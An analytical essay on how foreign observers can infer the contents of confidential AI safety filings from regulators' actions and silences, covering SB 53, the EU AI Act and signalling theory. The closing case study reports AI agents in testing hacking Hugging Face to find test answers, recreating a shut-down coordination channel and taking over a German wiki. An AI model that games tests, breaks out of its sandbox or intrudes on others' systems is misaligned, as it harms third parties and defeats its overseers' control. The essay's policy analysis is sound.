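# What regulators' public actions reveal about confidential AI safety filings

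## What developers file in confidence and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that began to apply in the European Union in 2025 and in California in 2026 require these companies to report to regulators on the dangers of their models and on certain serious incidents. Much of what they send consists of confidential filings, which are safety reports, incident reports and risk assessments that the law keeps from the public. Other governments have no right to read these filings, even though a model that gets out of control in one country can do damage in another.

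In a September 2026 case, outsiders learned that OpenAI had filed an incident report but not what it said. Thousands of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had taken over a German-language wiki. "We have indeed received an incident report," the European Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 7 September, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Regnier did not describe the contents and would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) said that OpenAI had reported an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not the wiki takeover. If that account is right,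 outsiders could not be sure which event the report described.

What could an analyst in Tokyo or Washington have learned about the report from that exchange? More generally, how much can a foreign observer reliably infer about confidential filings from a regulator's signals? A foreign observer is a government, or an analyst who works for one or is read by one, with no legal access to the filings. A signal is anything a regulator does, says or publishes that outsiders can see and might learn from, even if the regulator didn't intend to inform them. The answer has to start with the law, because an observer who doesn't know what triggers a signal can learn little from it.

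### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers file with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency.

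Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, according to the statute as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell whichever authority suits the emergency. That may be a police force, so the developer need not tell Cal OES first. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public can also file reports.

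As enacted, the law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only event that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

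This definition is California's reporting threshold, the legal test for whether an event must be reported to the regulator. The threshold is high enough that, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack that summer. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks its narrow scope was a mistake. For observers abroad, this means that if California's regulators say nothing about an alarming event, it may be only because nobody had to report it.

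Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, even if no incident has occurred. The agency's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the statute, which requires a summary every three months but lets a developer substitute "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the agency. An outsider who does not know the schedule cannot tell whether a summary is missing or not yet due.

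Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from company employees who raise safety concerns are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. Before sharing a report, they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

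Cal OES must publish a total or summary of the filings, with company names removed, every year from 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must also publish safety frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer breaks the law, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, which would put at least part of the dispute into court papers.

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal rule whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow that rule then counts as complying with SB 53 to the extent that it meets the federal standard, even if the rule doesn't require reports to California. If the state's numbers fall after such a designation, the reason might be that developers are reporting to the federal government instead.

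*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists other choices California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. Eight days after the study appeared, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

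### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its name for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report must include possible corrective measures.

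The law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

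That definition covers AI systems, which are finished products, while Article 55 covers the models inside them, so the definition fits only loosely. Article 55 also doesn't specify how many days developers have to report an incident. Those limits are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have signed to show that they comply. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW observed that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

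Lawyers disagree about which incidents the EU's AI Act requires developers to report. The Hugging Face break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

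Companies may also report more than they must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) checks the wiki takeover against the four outcomes and finds that none clearly applies, since, for example, nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. A company may file anyway, partly because the Commission accepts that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing concedes little. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this point with the EU's rules on notifying data breaches. Hennis is a compliance consultant working from public accounts, and if Euractiv is right that OpenAI never reported the wiki, the case is not an example of over-reporting. Either way, the law is unclear, so a report in Brussels does not prove that a serious incident in the Act's sense took place, and a missing report may result from one lawyer's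 reading of Article 2(8).

The AI Office holds more than incident reports. Signatories of the Code also send it a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risks, and a Model Report for each covered model, which gives the results of the risk assessment and the case for releasing the model. The public gets summaries of these documents at most. As Hennis notes, near misses, a category absent from the Act, are grounds under the Code for reassessing a Framework or updating a Model Report. Regulators could therefore learn of a close call through a routine update, without an incident report that a spokesman could confirm.

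Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and the experts who work for them to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. The AI Office also runs channels for complaints and whistleblowers and promises to keep what they submit confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

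### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to companies. Since then it has had graduated formal powers, which Christoph (2026) described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* shortly before they applied.

Before using its formal powers, the AI Office prefers to hold informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it expects to go on using, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If these conversations do not settle its concerns, the Office can send a request for information under Article 91, formally demanding that a company supply documents or answers. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when the information is insufficient or when the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission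 require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 backs all these requirements with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those refusals as for breaches of the substantive rules.

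A matter can also end with the company changing its conduct and no finding of infringement. Before an evaluation or a corrective measure, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company then offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission's enforcement steps are hard to interpret from outside. Its guidelines tell companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information, so a request to Meta, the most prominent of these companies, would be weaker evidence of a problem than the same request to a signatory. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so inaction over an older model may only mean that the deadline has not passed. A regulator may also choose not to act on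 a problem it knows about, and observers abroad cannot distinguish this forbearance from the absence of a problem.

### What the 2026 implementing regulation opens and what it protects

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, sets out the procedure for using these powers and has been in force since 10 August 2026. It makes very little of this procedure public. No article requires the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings, closed them or fined a company. The most visible step it requires is a call for expressions of interest when the Commission recruits outside experts to evaluate models, and the Commission does not need to issue one if it picks members of the Scientific Panel or uses a list it has already drawn up.

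The regulation also lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it may even order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding of infringement. The Commission may therefore have concerns even if it has not opened proceedings. A request for information is not always a sign of concern either, because officials have a procedural reason to send one whatever they expect to find. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and a request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period.

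Evaluations are especially hard for outsiders to see. The Commission can demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have, including to source code and model weights, and can make the provider turn off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The provider may then not know exactly what the Commission looked at, which limits what the provider could leak.

Only the company under investigation has a right to access the case file, and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. The Commission gives complete versions of most other documents only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance and who sign confidentiality terms. It can withhold particular documents even from them,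 and it does not disclose its internal papers.

Confidential material can reach the public by one route. The Commission can require a document's supplier to mark what is confidential, provide a non-confidential version, and briefly describe each deletion. If the supplier does not respond, the Commission may assume that nothing in the document is confidential. It may also decide that a passage is not secret, or that an overriding interest favors disclosure. It then gives the supplier at least a week's notice, and if the supplier objects, it can still publish after a reasoned decision. All of this is discretionary, so a foreign observer cannot count on disclosure.

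### New York, Illinois and China

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own AI safety laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred, while California allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish yearly reports. The law's duties start on 1 January 2027. A developer active in several states may then have to report the same event to several offices, each with its own practice on speaking to the press.

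China's rules focus more on AI services offered to the public than on frontier models themselves. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The algorithm filing is due within ten working days of launch and includes a self-assessment report. For the security assessment, the company checks its training data and tests its model's answers, largely for content that the state forbids. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and the assessments are not published, but the regulator publishes registries of the services and companies that have completed a filing. Incidents fall under general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have required network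 operators to report the more serious ones within hours.

### The kinds of signal

Most of what reaches a foreign observer comes from officials who chose to speak. On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Commission officials confirmed that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. No law required either disclosure. Virkkunen named no company in the remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The names of the two companies came from the press, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

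In the table, the fourth column concerns the public signal, since a regulator may have to take a step without having to announce it.

| Signal | Who emits it | What triggers it | Does the law require the public signal? | Does it name a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a report, or declining to discuss it | Commission spokespeople; Cal OES could do the same | Usually a journalist's question about an event already in the news | No | Yes, because the question does |
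| Statement that talks are under way | Commission officials | An incident that has become public | No | Usually |
| News of a request for information | Commission, often by way of the press | Insufficient documents, a suspected breach or routine supervision | No | Sometimes; the press may supply the name |
| Call for outside experts | Commission | A need for people to evaluate models | Usually, with exceptions | Not necessarily |
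| Opening or closing of proceedings | Commission | A suspected breach, or a conclusion that no fine is due | Not under the implementing regulation | Yes, if announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Commission, through the provider | Non-compliance, serious systemic risk or urgent danger | No, but users may notice that the model has gone | Yes, in effect |
| Fine | Commission | A finding that the provider broke the rules or obstructed an inquiry | Not under the implementing regulation | Yes, if announced |
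| Lawsuit for civil penalties | California Attorney General | An alleged violation of SB 53 | No duty to sue, but a suit creates court records | Yes |
| New guidance or reporting template | Any regulator | A new law, a timetable or lessons from filings | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Anonymized yearly report | Cal OES; New York's new office will also report yearly | The calendar | Yes, in California from 1 January 2027 | No, in California |
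| Registry entry | Cyberspace Administration of China | A completed filing | Set by China's filing rules | Yes |

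## Theory: when an action or a silence is informative

A regulator's behavior reveals something about a confidential filing only if a different filing would probably have led the regulator to behave differently. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a signal if the filing contains bad news divided by the probability of seeing it if the filing does not. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and an observer learns nothing about the filing, even from a dramatic signal. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such a signal neutral.

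### The likelihood ratio at work

An observer starts with an estimate of how likely bad news is and revises it by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. "Prior" means before the signal and "posterior" means after it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of filings contain serious news, such as a developer losing control of a model, and that the regulator visibly acts on 60% of those and on 5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio of an action is 60 divided by 5, or 12. An action therefore raises the odds of serious news from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of about 57%.

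Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 filings, 100 are serious, and the regulator acts on 60 of them. It also acts on 45 of the 900 harmless filings, so 60 of its 105 actions follow serious ones. It stays silent on the remaining 895, of which 40 are serious, so silence lowers the probability that a filing is serious only from 10% to about 4.5%. Silence is fairly weak evidence here because the regulator lets 40% of the serious filings pass without a visible response.

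If newspaper coverage of the event prompts the regulator to act half the time even when the filing is harmless, and the other numbers stay the same, the likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 1.2. An action then raises the probability only from 10% to about 12%. The table adds two more variations.

| Situation | Acts on serious filings | Acts on harmless filings | Chance of serious news after an action | Chance after silence |
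|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Press coverage prompts action on harmless filings | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Coverage prompts more action on serious filings too | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Too few staff to pursue most serious filings | 20% | 5% | 31% | 9% |

We can therefore learn little about a filing from an action that follows public news. This is true even if coverage makes the regulator more diligent about serious filings, as in the third row, although in that case silence during a public outcry is quite reassuring. Commission officials confirmed in July 2026 that they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the hacking incidents were already public by then, and it would have been odd for officials not to be talking to the companies.

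The news itself may still be a good reason to worry. An analyst who has read about an incident might put the chance of serious news at 50% before the regulator does anything. An action with a ratio of 1.2 then raises it to 55%. Counting the news twice, once directly and once through the action it prompted, would be a mistake.

Two signals with a ratio of 12 each would together raise the probability from 10% to 94%, but only if they are independent, meaning that, for a given filing, one does not make the other more likely. If a single article prompted both a statement that talks were under way and a request for information, the second signal adds little to the first.

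High confidence is hard to reach. To move from 10% to 90% confidence, an observer needs a combined ratio of 81. A regulator that acts on 60% of serious filings would have to act on fewer than 1 in 130 harmless ones for a single action to provide that ratio.

Observers can also agree about a signal and still disagree about the danger. Milgrom proved that ranking signals by their likelihood ratios gives the same order whatever estimate an observer starts from. If an analyst in Tokyo puts the probability of danger at 1% and one in Washington puts it at 30%, an action with a likelihood ratio of 12 should make both more worried, but it raises the first estimate to 11% and the second to 84%.

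A bigger step by the regulator need not mean a worse filing. Milgrom gave an example from business in which a higher profit can indicate less effort. A worker's effort lies between 0 and 0.9, and profit equals effort plus luck, which is worth either 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 is then possible only if the worker made no effort, but a profit of 0.1 requires some. Fines under the EU's AI Act could mislead in a similar way. The maximum depends on a company's worldwide turnover, so a large fine may reflect the company's size.

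### Signals and indices

Likelihood ratios depend partly on whether the regulator could have responded the same way whatever the filing contained. The political scientist Robert Jervis took up this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, a 1970 book on how states judge one another. Snyder explains in a 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, that Jervis separated signals, which a government can send easily, from indices, which are hard to fake because faking them would take too great a sacrifice or because they are too much a part of what the government is. A promise of peace is a signal in this narrow sense, while the withdrawal of an army is closer to an index.

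Snyder treats the pair as earlier names for what are now called cheap talk and costly signals. The match is not exact, because an index need not be costly. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives the example of an observer who believes governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home. That observer will treat social unrest as an index of aggressive intentions, since no government is likely to stage unrest to send a false message.

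The table places the regulatory signals on Jervis's scale, from easiest to hardest to fake. "Faking" here means only that the regulator could produce the signal even if the filing were harmless, and it need not involve dishonesty.

| Signal | How easy is it to fake? | What it is the best evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing concern, or declining to comment | Very easy, since words are free and nobody can check them | The regulator's habits with the press |
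| New guidance or reporting template | Easy, since regulators revise these for many reasons | The regulator's current priorities |
| Confirming a report, or saying that talks are under way | Easy when the filing is harmless, but the company could expose an outright lie | That the report or the talks exist |
| Request for information | Fairly easy, at the price of some staff time | That officials want documents or answers |
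| Call for outside experts | Harder, since evaluations take money and months | That officials want to be able to test models |
| Opening of proceedings | Harder, since dropping the case may be embarrassing | That officials suspect a breach |
| Fine or lawsuit | Very hard, since a court may review the evidence | A breach that officials think they can prove |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Very hard, since the company loses sales and will probably fight | That officials see grave danger or defiance |
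| Anonymized yearly report | Very hard without falsifying an official record | How many events companies reported |
| Registry entry | Very hard, since the company can check it | That the company completed a filing |

The last two rows show that a signal can be hard to fake without being very informative. An entry in China's registry is solid proof that a company filed, but almost no evidence about whether the product is dangerous. Similarly, closing a case without a fine is good evidence about the case but weaker evidence about the model, because the company may have fixed the problem before the case closed.

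Regulators reveal some useful indices unintentionally, such as a sudden burst of hiring in one specialty. These indices work only while the regulator does not realize that anyone is watching. Jervis was interested in how governments manipulate indices as well as signals. A regulator that learned foreign analysts were studying its job advertisements could easily reword them.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the audience cannot verify it. Such messages can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender will not reveal the exact truth, but may truthfully reveal which of several ranges it falls in.

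In a simple version of the model, the severity of a filing runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A foreign observer wants to be exactly as alarmed as the severity warrants, while the regulator wants the observer's alarm to be 0.1 lower than that. The regulator can then credibly convey only whether severity is above or below 0.7. An observer who hears "below" assumes the average of that range, 0.35, and one who hears "above" assumes 0.85. If severity is exactly 0.7, the regulator would like the observer's alarm to be 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie on either side of the line. With finer categories, the regulator would be tempted to understate severity, and the observer would stop believing it.

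If the gap between the two sides' wishes is 0.02, the regulator can use up to five categories. If the gap is 0.25 or more, nothing it says is credible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes, states that at the extremes, a sender and receiver with the same interests can communicate everything, and talk in a zero-sum game is useless.

For a foreign observer, a soothing phrase could describe a wide range of incidents. In the example, the regulator could honestly say "under control" about anything from a trivial glitch to a fairly serious failure. It might be more precise with an allied government in private, but a public statement reaches the company, investors, voters and rival governments at once, and the regulator's interests differ from theirs by different amounts.

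A statement that is easy to make can also have serious consequences for the speaker. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), studied states that threaten one another over security. A threat may damage relations well beyond the matter in dispute, so a state that cares little about the matter has a reason not to make one. States that do make threats are therefore more likely to mean them. A regulator that publicly names a company takes a comparable risk, because the company may stop volunteering information and its home government may object. Naming a company unprompted is thus better evidence of concern than answering a question about a company that a journalist has already named.

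### Costly signals

The classic example of a costly signal comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. In Milgrom's summary, talented workers buy more education to show employers that they are talented. The signal works because education is harder for the less talented. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, having one would not distinguish the two groups.

A fine has this property to some degree, because if the company challenges it in court, the Commission is more likely to suffer a public defeat when its evidence is weak. A request for information is a weaker signal because it takes about the same amount of work whether the filing is alarming or dull.

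Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when they mobilize troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down. A regulator sinks costs when it spends months of expert time evaluating a model. It ties its hands when it publicly gives a company a deadline, since it will look weak if the date passes and nothing happens.

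Fearon's leaders are trying to show how much they care about a dispute. His theory is harder to apply here because outsiders are uncertain about both what the filing contains and how tough the regulator is. A zealous regulator with a mild filing and a timid one with an alarming filing may take the same step. When acting has drawbacks for the regulator, action shows that it cared enough to accept them. To infer what the filing contains, an observer also has to know how readily that regulator usually acts.

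Observers do not always weigh costly signals as they should in theory. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders often relied on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly actions. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military hardware, which they were practiced at counting. Leaders who already distrusted the other side also tended to explain away reassuring behavior. Yarhi-Milo did not ask who judged correctly, but the pattern suggests that a minister may remember a commissioner's sharp remark and overlook a dull procedural notice that is better evidence.

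### When silence is bad news

Silence can count against whoever stays silent. In Milgrom's model of a sale, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. Milgrom found that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters, and credited essentially the same argument to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman. Economists call this process unraveling.

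Suppose five AI developers have risk assessments with different grades, from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), and each is free to publish its grade. If all five kept quiet, the public would assume an average grade of 3, so the developers with a 1 and a 2 would publish. The average among those still silent would then be 4, so the developer with a 3 would publish too. That would raise the average to 4.5, so the developer with a 4 would publish, and everyone could work out that the last one has a 5. The public would end up assuming the worst about anything withheld, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism."

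Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Readers of the short public summaries that companies release in place of full safety reports could reasonably make the same assumption.

All this assumes the audience knows that the silent party has something to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption. A company's manager may have no news, and investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding something. Managers with good enough news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent because investors will think they may be uninformed.

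Unraveling weakens quickly as outsiders become less sure that a filing exists. Suppose that 10% of filings are serious, and that a regulator is free to speak and would announce a harmless filing but conceal a serious one. If outsiders are certain that there is a filing, silence proves that it is serious. If they think there is a 90% chance of a filing, silence implies a 47% chance that a serious one exists. That figure falls to 9% when the chance of a filing is 50%, and to about 2% when it is 20%, barely more than before the silence. Foreign observers usually have no idea whether a developer has filed an incident report, so they are near the bottom of this range.

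Public news can change that. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's analysis to cases where investors learn of bad news on their own. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, an official who answers an alarming article with reassuring details from a filing reveals that the regulator already had the filing. A public incident also gives outsiders better reason to think a report exists. Continued silence would then be more suspicious if the regulator were free to speak.

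### Silence from a regulator under secrecy rules

AI regulators are usually not free to discuss the filings they receive. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act and the confidentiality provisions of California's SB 53 restrict the release of filings whether they contain good news or bad. If a regulator would be silent either way, the likelihood ratio of its silence is 1, and the silence is not evidence of what a filing contains.

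Officials have some discretion over whether to comment, as when the Commission's spokesman confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report. Their silence is informative to the extent that it departs from habit. Suppose a spokesman comments on 90% of harmless filings but only 50% of serious ones, and that 10% of filings are serious. A refusal to comment is then five times as likely for a serious filing as for a harmless one, and it raises the probability that the filing is serious from 10% to 36%. If the spokesman never comments on filings, the probability stays at 10%. To know which case applies, an observer needs a long record of what the regulator said and did not say. AI regulators do not yet have one, and the AI Office has had its formal powers only since August 2026.

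Outsiders also cannot be sure what the regulator wants them to believe. Milgrom's salesman always wants to sell more, so the buyer knows that withheld facts are unfavorable. A regulator may want to play down a danger to protect a domestic company, or play it up to win a larger budget. It may also act to protect its reputation, a motive economists model separately. If an observer does not know whether the regulator wants to play a danger up or down, even voluntary silence has no clear meaning.

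Unraveling applies somewhat better to developers than to regulators, because these confidentiality rules mainly bind officials and generally do not stop a company from publishing what it wrote. A company that boasts about its safety record but keeps quiet after a well-known incident invites more suspicion than a silent regulator. Yet companies also have innocent reasons to withhold information. Dye noted that some information is proprietary, meaning its release could affect the company's future earnings. A detailed account of a security flaw could also help the next attacker.

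People often misread silence even when it should be easy to interpret. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Under full unraveling, senders would have revealed unfavorable information too, but they tended to reveal only favorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Foreign observers seldom get such feedback, because the filings stay sealed. They could also easily make the opposite mistake and read guilt into a silence that the law requires, which the experiments did not test.

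### Other causes of action and inaction

Before drawing conclusions about a filing, an observer has to consider what else could have caused the regulator's action or silence. Reporting thresholds come first because they determine whether the regulator received an incident report at all. Limitation periods and compliance deadlines can also cause both bursts of activity and long quiet periods.

Staffing most affects how informative silence is. If a regulator has so few investigators that it acts on only 20% of serious filings, as in the last row of the first table, silence lowers the probability of serious news only from 10% to about 9%. A newly hired team can instead produce many requests at once about filings that had gone unexamined for months. An observer can't infer from either change whether the models have become more dangerous.

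Politics can lead a regulator to act or to hold back. Officials may want to be seen acting before a parliamentary hearing or an election, and they may hold back during trade talks with the country where the company is based. That country's government has an advantage in interpreting the regulator's silence, since it may know that its own diplomats have been pressing the regulator to be lenient.

A regulator that fears losing in court will choose the cases it can prove. A company that missed a filing deadline is easier to fine than one whose model behaved strangely for reasons nobody understands. Litigation risk can therefore lead a regulator to act on minor breaches and stay silent about serious ones that are hard to prove, the opposite of what an observer would expect.

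Forbearance is the hardest of these causes to detect. A regulator that knows of a problem may take no public action because the company is already fixing it or because publicity would help attackers. If forbearance is most common in the most serious cases, silence could be a sign of danger.

Comparing cases can rule out some of these explanations. If the Commission sends the same request to a dozen developers in one week, we learn almost nothing about any one of them. A request is stronger evidence that officials read something that troubled them if it goes to a single company that has signed the Code of Practice and has not been in the news, and no deadline is near.

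## What officials said after AI agents escaped testing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI systems they were training or testing had got into other organizations' computers. Officials in California and Brussels then faced public questions about what the companies had told them. We can compare several of the officials' answers with what companies, reporters and outside investigators have since disclosed.

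### What happened at Hugging Face and on the German wiki

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July to look for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

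According to Küsters, two OpenAI employees told a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August that the company had found and shut down a channel through which the agents shared their work, but that it reappeared within two days. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that about 1,200 agents had discovered the channel and 700 had joined the attack.

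Mission Local reported that OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs. In August, the company's Kyla Guru told California legislators that the search had found three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organizations. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has the transcript.

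The wiki takeover began earlier but became public later. DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers, run by Helmut Leitner, a freelance software developer in Graz, Austria. Agents left about 18,000 posts there over several weeks starting in May, according to Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*. Euractiv reports several hundred agents, while a report from the news agency AFP in the Malaysian newspaper The Star puts the number in the thousands. The site received visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI in June and July, apparently to track the agents.

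Leitner learned of the incident only on 27 August, from independent researchers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters broke the story on 4 September and reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day, and Nolan (2026) stresses in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it did so only after the Reuters report.

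Leitner told Euractiv that he had not contacted any European regulator because he did not know which one to approach. So if the Commission knew about the wiki before late August, it almost certainly learned of it from OpenAI.

### California: an incident below the threshold

Cal OES, the agency that receives filings under California's SB 53, discussed the Hugging Face attack at a State Assembly hearing on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, the agency's deputy director for homeland security, whether anyone had submitted reports through the state's online portal. Snow said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

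An outsider could safely infer that the agency believed OpenAI had no legal duty to report the attack. No account of the attack mentions any injuries, and Snow had already told the committee that the summer's incidents became known through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation. A Cal OES spokesperson later took the same position, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The Attorney General, who enforces the law and has announced an investigation into the hack, could still disagree.

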